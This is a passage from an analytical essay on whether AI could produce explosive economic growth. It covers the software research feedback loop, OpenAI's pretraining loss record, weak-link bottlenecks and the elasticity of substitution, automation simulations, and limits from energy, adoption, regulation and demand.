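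Raising the score by one point requires software about 15 percent more efficient. If β is 1, that efficiency gain requires about 15 percent more research. A one-point gain therefore leads to another only if it makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the top of the range was a twofold gain, which would give only 4 percent per point.

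A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9 percent per point, each 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 percent.

The conclusion that the loop falls short also depends on β. If software improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. The 9 percent figure is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining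 acceleration soon.

### How fast the loop can turn

The formulas so far treat progress as continuous, but a better model can help with research only after a company has trained it. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Suppose software efficiency, S, grows like the inputs in Roodman's example of increasing returns, from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If every generation takes six months, software is 1,806 times as efficient after two years, but its efficiency never becomes infinite. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so they must get shorter quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to more than any finite number of years,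 so they never produce a singularity, however much each one improves the software.

Ord doubts that the time between one generation of AI and the next can approach zero. Redesigning the tools around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced people in that cycle, settle at a fast but steady rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and then level off near some limit.

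Ord's argument implies that growth could stop accelerating well before the date of the singularity in the six-year simulation. But it leaves explosive growth possible, because growth of 30 percent a year does not require a singularity. Rising growth rates also would not show that a singularity was coming. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising by ten points a month, output would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite at every date.

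### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published previously private company measurements that provide new evidence on the speed of AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that the best single guide to this progress is pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better.

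Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the record. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. In the usual units, this means that the probability a model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

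This is a large change, but we can't estimate β from it, because that requires comparing progress with the effort behind it, and the record covers only progress. If OpenAI suddenly put seven times as much research into pretraining and λ were 1, progress would at first be seven times as fast whether β was 0.5 or 3. Loss also falls when a company trains a larger model without any new ideas. But extra computing power usually lowers loss by less and less, so steady growth in model size would not explain the break.

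In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem, so two years of human research took effect at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the resulting model in those terms. The record fits this explanation fairly well, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If the gains since February 2026 are also spread over the two preceding years, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, a little under three times the earlier rate, which would still be an acceleration but a much smaller one.

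Some of the break could also come from the measurement, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces and tested them on a small amount of text. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also misses much of what makes AI useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. That stage can have a large effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

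Capability scores have accelerated too, but at different times. nostalgebraist (2024) later pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company has had only one such acceleration. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's, so both may reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also places the acceleration at about the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

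AI progress has therefore probably sped up, but most of the speed-up so far has plausible one-time causes other than AI doing the research. A self-sustaining loop should keep raising the rate of progress after those causes have had their effect.

### From faster AI to faster GDP growth

AI could improve very quickly while the economy grew at close to its usual rate. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, f_Y links AI labour to the production of goods. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in producing goods, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by 1,000^0.05, an increase of about 41 percent. For output to grow by 30 percent in one year this way, AI labour would have to multiply 190-fold. Automating more of production would have a much larger effect.

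Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. They expect rapid progress first in fields like software and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and slower progress in messier work. Narrow progress could still spread if, for example, AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

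Growth could also explode without a software explosion if AI took over enough hardware research and production. Finding that β for software is high would therefore make explosive growth less likely, and probably later, but would not rule it out.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

If OpenAI published how much computing power it used to train each model, its loss record would show how much of the fall in loss came from better methods. Its yearly spending on researchers, experiments and running AI systems would show how fast research effort grew. Together, these figures would give a far better estimate of β for software than any now available.

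A company could test whether chips limit research by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses extra AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, chips would not limit research much.

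Randomised trials could also compare research teams that use successive models, to see whether each extra point of capability makes them 15 percent more productive. The trials would have to cover whole research projects, because a tool that doubles the speed of coding may barely speed up a project that is waiting for results. Ord proposes that governments require AI companies to report their generation times as well.

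All of these would come from AI companies, but hardware has the most weight in the explosion condition. Chip designers and manufacturers would need to report how much of their research AI does and how long an improved design takes to become a working chip.

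## Whether tasks that machines cannot do will hold growth back

AI research could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy still needed people to wire houses, teach children and look after patients. If output depends on that work and machines do not learn to do it, rapid progress elsewhere may add little to growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this is the main reason economists tend to expect small effects from AI while AI researchers tend to expect large ones.

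### The cost disease

Suppose the economy spends half its money on work that machines do and half on work that people do. Machines become 10 percent more productive each year and people 1 percent. At first, overall productivity grows by 5.5 percent a year, the average of the two. After about half a century, the price of machine work relative to people's work has fallen to a hundredth of its starting level. With σ at 0.5, buyers now use ten times as much machine work relative to people's work. At a hundredth of the relative price, this makes spending on machine work a tenth of spending on people's work, so the machines' share of all spending has dropped from 50 to 9 percent. Overall productivity then grows by 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 1, or about 1.8 percent a year, even though machines are still improving by 10 percent a year.

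William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Economists call it the cost disease because the slowly improving work keeps getting more expensive relative to other work. In the usual example, farms became far more productive, food became cheap, and farming's share of GDP and jobs shrank toward zero. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

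The cost disease depends on σ being below one. If σ were 2, buyers would spend a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper, and growth would speed up toward the machines' rate of 10 percent.

### What free work is worth

The same reasoning gives the gain from making a group of tasks completely free. If those tasks take a share s of spending today and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

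(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this is simply 1/(1−s). The table gives output as a multiple of its present level.

| Tasks' share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) uses a σ of 0.3 and assumes that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Under these assumptions, infinitely productive AI in all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth.

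That calculation leaves out the workers whom AI replaces. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs, labour there would double, and the gain would rise from 19 to about 48 percent even without any new machines. This larger gain would still be a level effect.

Weak links also matter within a single job. Jones gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but their number and pay have since risen because they do more than read scans. Jones expects a different outcome for jobs in which AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

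### Steady growth with ever more automation

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, yet growth at the frontier has not sped up for the last 150 years. Aghion and colleagues show how both can be true. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do. When machines take over a task, its workers move to the tasks that remain. If there are enough machines, output per person ends up proportional to (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), which means that

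growth rate = automation rate / (1−σ)

where the automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At 1 percent a year and a σ of 0.5, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Half of that comes from having 1 percent more labour for each remaining task, and half from having fewer slow tasks to hold back the rest.

In Aghion and colleagues' example, machines each year take over 1 percent of the tasks people still do. By the time people do only half of all tasks, machines are taking over just one in two hundred of all tasks each year, but growth is still 2 percent. After 300 years, people do only 5 percent of tasks. Labour still earns about two thirds of all income in the long run, because the few tasks left to people are the scarce ones.

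The result shows that growth can stay steady as automation continues, but not that it will. Aghion and colleagues assume the automation rate and say that economists do not know enough to predict it. If AI raised the rate from 1 to 5 percent a year, growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Official statistics do not record the automation rate, so Jones and Tonetti tried to measure it using Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They asked it to list 100 or more of an industry's essential tasks that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals.

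By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this automation alone would raise labour's productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. The measured increase was 2.3 percent, which leaves almost nothing to be explained by better management or by people getting better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix without a computer than one in 1950 was. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

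Next they asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The work machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42 percent by 2023. Further improvement in that work would then have added little to growth. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage points a year lower than the actual 1.2 percent, a loss of 87 percent.

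Firms switch from people to machines when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so they save nothing at that moment. They gain afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. The switch by itself therefore didn't produce 87 percent of growth.

The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true automation rate was half as high, the machines' lead over people could have been as small as 0.1 points a year, which would remove most of the case that automation drove growth. The loss also depends on σ, and is 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and 134 percent when σ is 0.5. For the loss to be 134 percent, everything other than automation, including people's skill at given tasks, would have to have got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year since 1950. That is hard to believe, so either σ is well below 0.5 or ChatGPT overestimated how fast automation spread.

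The results have also changed between drafts. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) put the machines' lead at 5 points a year or more, while the March draft put it at 3 or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave on 12 February, says automation accounted for "around half" of past growth.

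### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which better ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. They set β at about 3, so ideas get much harder to find, and keep σ at 0.3.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2 percent. In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before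 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

Jones and Tonetti call this explosion notably slow. But growth must pass Davidson's threshold of 30 percent before income becomes infinite. So if machines improve everywhere as fast as the simulation assumes, weak links delay explosive growth, but it still arrives by the middle of the century, even with a low σ.

In the first simulation, the results are almost the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks always require people, but eventually this matters more than anything else. Growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if they can never do 3 percent of tasks, it falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

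A third possibility is that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Long-run growth then depends on the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back, which they call Φ:

long-run growth rate = Φ × population growth / (1−Φ)

The first simulation sets Φ at 0.95 and assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year. Economic growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. With Φ at 0.90, it would eventually reach 9 percent. If Φ is 1 or higher, growth explodes. If Φ is below 1 and population is constant, growth fades to zero, as in Jones's older models. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell which of these outcomes would occur, and the United Nations expects world population to be falling by the end of the century. The simulation is therefore a reasonable guide to growth over the next few decades, but not to growth after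 that.

Jones presented revised results on 1 May 2026. The fast simulation, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", projected growth of 7.3 percent in 2030, up from 6.1 in the earlier version, and 13.0 percent in 2040, up from 9.6. The slow simulation barely changed. It put 2060 income 19 percent above trend in Jones's February slides, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, reports that the later version uses a σ of 0.2. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other settings.

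### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. The paper divides US workers into two groups. The first is the 62 percent in management, professional, sales and office jobs, whose tasks AI can do or assist with. The second includes builders and electricians, whose work AI does not directly affect. In the paper's model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with σ at 0.5.

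The three scenarios differ mainly in how many tasks AI can handle, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it helps when they do. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI can handle | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
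| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The gain in TFP roughly follows the formula that Acemoglu and Aghion used. For the substantial scenario it is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, representing a 57 percent productivity gain. GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable, and by 2030 the capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would have been.

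In the extreme scenario, pay in the weak-link jobs, which AI cannot do, is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, while pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower. Total labour income hardly changes, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

Faster research adds little to the stock of ideas. Research receives a set share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, the research budget also grows by 32 percent. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. By 2030 the extra growth has had only a few years to add up, so the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. Even if the larger budget lasted forever, the stock would end up only about 10 percent larger, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

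This result follows largely from how the model pays for research. The research budget grows by a third, which is far less than the increase in research effort that Davidson and others have in mind when they discuss virtual researchers. New ideas in the model also do not improve AI, since each scenario fixes AI's abilities in advance. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound and that the model cannot produce a singularity. The scenarios are more useful for showing how much growth AI could bring before any such feedback. In the extreme scenario, growth is 15 percent a year, even though σ is only 0.5.

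### How low the elasticity is

The best evidence on σ is indirect, because economists have mostly estimated how easily capital replaces labour across whole firms or industries. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that argues for an average of 0.3, and recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ because firms can give some tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

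Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 is based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other occupation-based estimates are above one, and at such values the cost disease would disappear.

Computers provide a more direct test. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing easily replaced other inputs, businesses would now spend a much larger share of their income on it. Computers' share of US business income rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. A σ below one would produce this pattern, and it is the strongest evidence for weak links because the price of computing fell so much.

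All of this evidence comes from machines that could do only certain tasks. A computer in 2005 could not take over a receptionist's job, however cheap it was, so computers' share of income was bound to shrink once firms had enough of them. The share going to AI that keeps learning new tasks might not shrink in the same way. But this is an argument about the automation rate, not about σ. σ measures how well one task replaces another, whoever does them, and a house still needs both wiring and plumbing after robots have learned to do the wiring.

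Bayesian Investor similarly argues that σ stops mattering once people no longer do the scarce tasks. This is mostly right about limits from human labour, but something else would then limit growth, and the post suggests energy.

### Outrunning the bottleneck

For output per person to grow by 30 percent a year, the steady-growth formula requires machines to take over 15 percent of the remaining human tasks each year if σ is 0.5, or 21 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent a year in the past. Automation would have to be roughly ten times as fast as that, and there would have to be enough new machines to do the work.

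Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Their condition for an explosion depends on AI's shares of the work, measured by spending. These shares stay constant as AI gets cheaper only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is one. If σ is lower, the share of spending that goes to AI's tasks shrinks, which weakens the feedback behind the explosion unless AI keeps taking over new tasks.

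Suppose AI does 80 percent of tasks, and the cost of its work halves each year relative to people's. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, spending on AI relative to people would fall by 29 percent a year if AI took over no new tasks. To prevent that fall, the human share of tasks would have to drop from 20 to 15 percent in the first year, and by at least a quarter of what remains each year after that. The faster AI improves, the faster it has to take over new tasks, so rapid progress in only a few fields would not keep its share of spending from falling.

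One recent model suggests that machines will be slow to take over the last tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that machines learn from data. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and helps them take over new ones. In the long run, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks as a power of time, which is slower than shrinking at any constant percentage rate. If the share fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, each halving would take twice as long as the one before.

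Growth can still become explosive in their model as capital accumulates, although wages stagnate. One reason, *Data-Driven Automation* explains, is that when σ is low, more capital goes to the tasks for which machines have little data, because those tasks hold back the rest. The spread of automation then outweighs the cost disease, and capital's share of income rises. Growth can therefore be fast even if the last tasks are automated slowly, depending on how quickly investment can raise output in these bottleneck tasks.

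### Robots and the remaining human tasks

Korinek and colleagues classify jobs that earn about 37 percent of GDP as cognitive. If AI did all of that work for free and robots did not improve, output would rise by about 60 percent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, or roughly double if everyone AI replaced moved into other jobs. Doubling over ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year. More machines would raise growth further, but lasting explosive growth would be hard to reach without robots that can do physical work.

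Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. It therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fast simulation. The post argues that robots can now learn roughly as well as people and mainly need more data, more computing power and better hardware. It cites ALOHA Unleashed and π0, two robot-learning systems from 2024, as signs that software can make up for clumsy robot hands.

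This forecast relies on progress in cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. Bayesian Investor cites METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, but METR mostly measures work on a computer, where mistakes do little harm and an AI can practise millions of times. Self-driving cars are a reason for more caution. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since a robot car won the US defence department's desert race in 2005, and driving is a single task with a huge amount of data. The counterargument is that the engineers of 2005 had to build a system just for driving, whereas a general-purpose robot could apply what it learned in one job to the next.

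Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about current AI and are not much help here. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

### What would settle the question

Automation rates are the easiest to check. At Jones and Tonetti's historical pace, the human share of tasks in US business should fall from 19 percent in 2023 to about 18 percent in 2026. At the pace that 30 percent growth requires with σ at 0.5, it would fall to about 12 percent. Researchers could distinguish between these paces within a few years by using a careful survey. People who know each industry would need to check the task lists, since two AI-generated estimates might differ by more than six percentage points even if there were no real difference in automation.

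Economists could estimate σ from prices and spending. Translation, customer support and programming have become much cheaper for firms that use AI. If those firms now spend a smaller share of their budgets on this work, while output in the rest of the firm hardly grows, σ is low. National figures for AI spending are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that σ is high or that AI is taking over new tasks.

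Relative wages would show which tasks are scarce. If electricians' and nurses' pay rises much faster than programmers' and accountants', cognitive work is becoming abundant and physical work is holding output back. If electricians' pay then stalls too, while construction keeps expanding, robots are probably removing that limit.

The most informative number for robots would be their full cost per hour of useful work in unfamiliar places, including supervision and repairs. A robot that can rewire one test house shows that machines can do the task, but the bottleneck disappears only when sending a robot to most houses costs contractors less than sending an electrician.

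## Whether resources, adoption, demand or rules would cap growth

Even machines that could do nearly every task would need power, buildings, customers and permission to operate. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding but expect output to follow slowly. They call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and Moll has bet money on a similar view.

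They argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

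They also advise people to first estimate how much richer they will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate from that.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,600 |

If growth stays at 2 percent for five years, the economy must then grow about 25 percent a year for ten years to expand tenfold within 15. This calculation is a good check on careless forecasts, but it mostly tests what people find believable.

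The list of assumptions is a little too strict. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's routes to explosive growth, cheap AI workers are enough even if technology does not improve, so the fifth assumption is not always necessary. The assumptions are also linked, because AI that could automate research would probably also help firms build power plants and fend off attacks. If each assumption had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time, but the links between them probably make the true chance higher than such a calculation suggests.

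### Nine objections and their odds

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu considered most of the same obstacles and judged how likely each was to prevent growth of 30 percent a year if AI could do most human work.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Countries have too much to gain from AI to hold back together for decades |
| Too little land, energy or capital | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold |
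| Slow automation | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI too unreliable to trust | 10–33% | People would probably need to supervise only a modest share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Statistical agencies would adapt |
| Research too hard | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers could raise output anyway |
| Preference for human-made goods | 1–10% | It covers too few tasks |
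| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Laws of physics | 1–10% | The economy is still far from these limits |

If the obstacles were independent, and the first five each had a 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth and the rest 5 percent each, there would be a 27 percent chance that none of them blocked it. Erdil and Besiroglu put that chance at 33 to 66 percent, because they expect the obstacles to be serious or minor together, depending on how much problem-solving power AI turns out to have. They consider any figure below 20 percent unreasonably low. These figures are judgments, and they depend heavily on how closely the obstacles are linked.

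### Energy, land and construction

Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade multiplies output by almost 14. Worldwide, energy use per unit of output has been falling by roughly 1 to 2 percent a year. The table shows how much energy the decade of growth would require at that rate of decline and at faster ones.

| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | Energy use after ten years (today = 1) | Supply added in the tenth year alone |
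|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.06 |

If output grew by 30 percent a year and energy use per unit of output fell by 2 percent a year, the world would have to add more than twice its present energy supply in the tenth year alone. Energy use would stay flat only if energy per unit of output fell by 23 percent a year. A fall of 10 percent a year is conceivable if most of the growth comes from software, medical advice and better designs, but it would be at least five times the recent pace.

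There is enough energy in principle, but collecting it takes land. People use about 20 terawatts, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 0.01 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth. (Other figures in their paper imply 0.1 percent, which is too high.) An 11.3-fold increase over a decade would raise energy use to about 225 terawatts. If solar farms yielded an average of 10 watts per square metre of ground, they would cover 22.5 million square kilometres, which is fifteen times the area of all built-up land today and more than a fifth of the habitable land. The land needed could be half that or less, because electric machines waste less energy than engines and nuclear plants need little space. But a second decade at the same pace would multiply energy use by 11 again, and solar farms on that scale would not fit on the Earth's land.

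Land and energy therefore seem unlikely to prevent a first decade of explosive growth, but they could well end it during the second. If efficiency does not improve, the hundredfold expansion that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate would allow about 18 years of 30 percent growth. The same limit is more severe in Roodman's simulation, where output collapses as resources run down.

Construction could become a problem sooner. If 5 percent of buildings and equipment wears out each year and the stock keeps pace with output, an economy growing by 3 percent a year has to build the equivalent of 8 percent of its existing stock each year. In the first year of 30 percent growth, it would have to build 35 percent, more than four times as much. By the tenth year, construction would be about 46 times today's level.

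Building also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting investment move only gradually toward the amount that people save. If growth without delays would be g, and investment closes the gap at rate v per year, then

growth rate = (√(v² + 4vg) − v) / 2

Suppose g is 30 percent. If investment needs one year to move halfway to its target, v is 0.69 and the economy grows by about 23 percent a year. If it needs five years, v is 0.14 and growth is about 15 percent. Either delay keeps growth below the threshold, though Erdil and Besiroglu call the effect of such delays minor. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also raised concerns about delays for power plants, data centres and robot factories.

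In reply, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. Besiroglu also cites double-digit catch-up growth as a precedent in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Catch-up growth is reasonable evidence of how fast people can build things, though not of how fast they can invent them. However, China could buy machines, fuel and ore from a much larger world economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

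### Slow adoption

Firms often take decades to adopt a new technology. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a power source in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, predicts that AI will spread in a series of S-shaped waves that together would speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time.

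Adoption would have to be very slow to prevent explosive growth. If output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth averages 12 percent a year, but if the same rise takes 35 years, growth averages 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible gap between AI's first visible effects on the economy and full automation.

They add that steady automation brings most of its growth near the end. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of all tasks each year. By the formula for steady growth with automation, output per person quadruples in the 50 years it takes the human share of tasks to fall from 100 to 50 percent, growing less than 3 percent a year. It also quadruples as the human share falls from 10 to 5 percent, but that takes only five years, with growth of 32 percent a year.

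This reply assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. If machines instead take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, as in Aghion and colleagues' example, the final burst of growth does not happen.

### Rules, distrust and taste

Governments could limit the size of training runs, restrict the data developers use, or require human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Limits on training runs also become less effective as methods improve. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a limit would have to be 13 to 100 times lower after five years to keep covering systems of the same ability.

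Their historical example is Britain's ban on the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded it from the 1780s until Parliament repealed it in the 1840s. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from foreigners who wanted it. A ban on AI in a country's own hospitals would be easier to enforce, because the government can inspect them.

Distrust and taste could keep people in some jobs even if no law required it. Firms may not let an AI system make large decisions if they cannot predict what it will do. Customers may also prefer to be served by a person. Machines can pour coffee, yet the Foundation for American Innovation notes that baristas in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips in 2023.

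These tasks would be weak links, so they would cap output. Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on human work for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. If σ is 0.7, output could still grow at least 2,000-fold. If people had to do a quarter of tasks and σ was a third, output could grow only eightfold, which would take eight years at 30 percent a year. A quarter of tasks is a pessimistic assumption, but a σ of a third is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

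Cyberattacks would have to do heavy damage every year to have a similar effect. To hold growth at 10 percent a year in an economy that would otherwise grow by 30 percent, they would have to destroy about 15 percent of output each year. A single attack, however bad, would only cause a one-time loss.

### Who would buy the output

Most forecasts of AI's effects consider how much the economy could produce. Diane Coyle complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that few people ask what the extra output would be for. A related worry is that workers who lose their wages to AI could not buy what AI produces.

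In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income, so total demand is 200 items a day, although the machines could supply 10,000.

His model of a whole economy leaves out investment at first:

output = baseline spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

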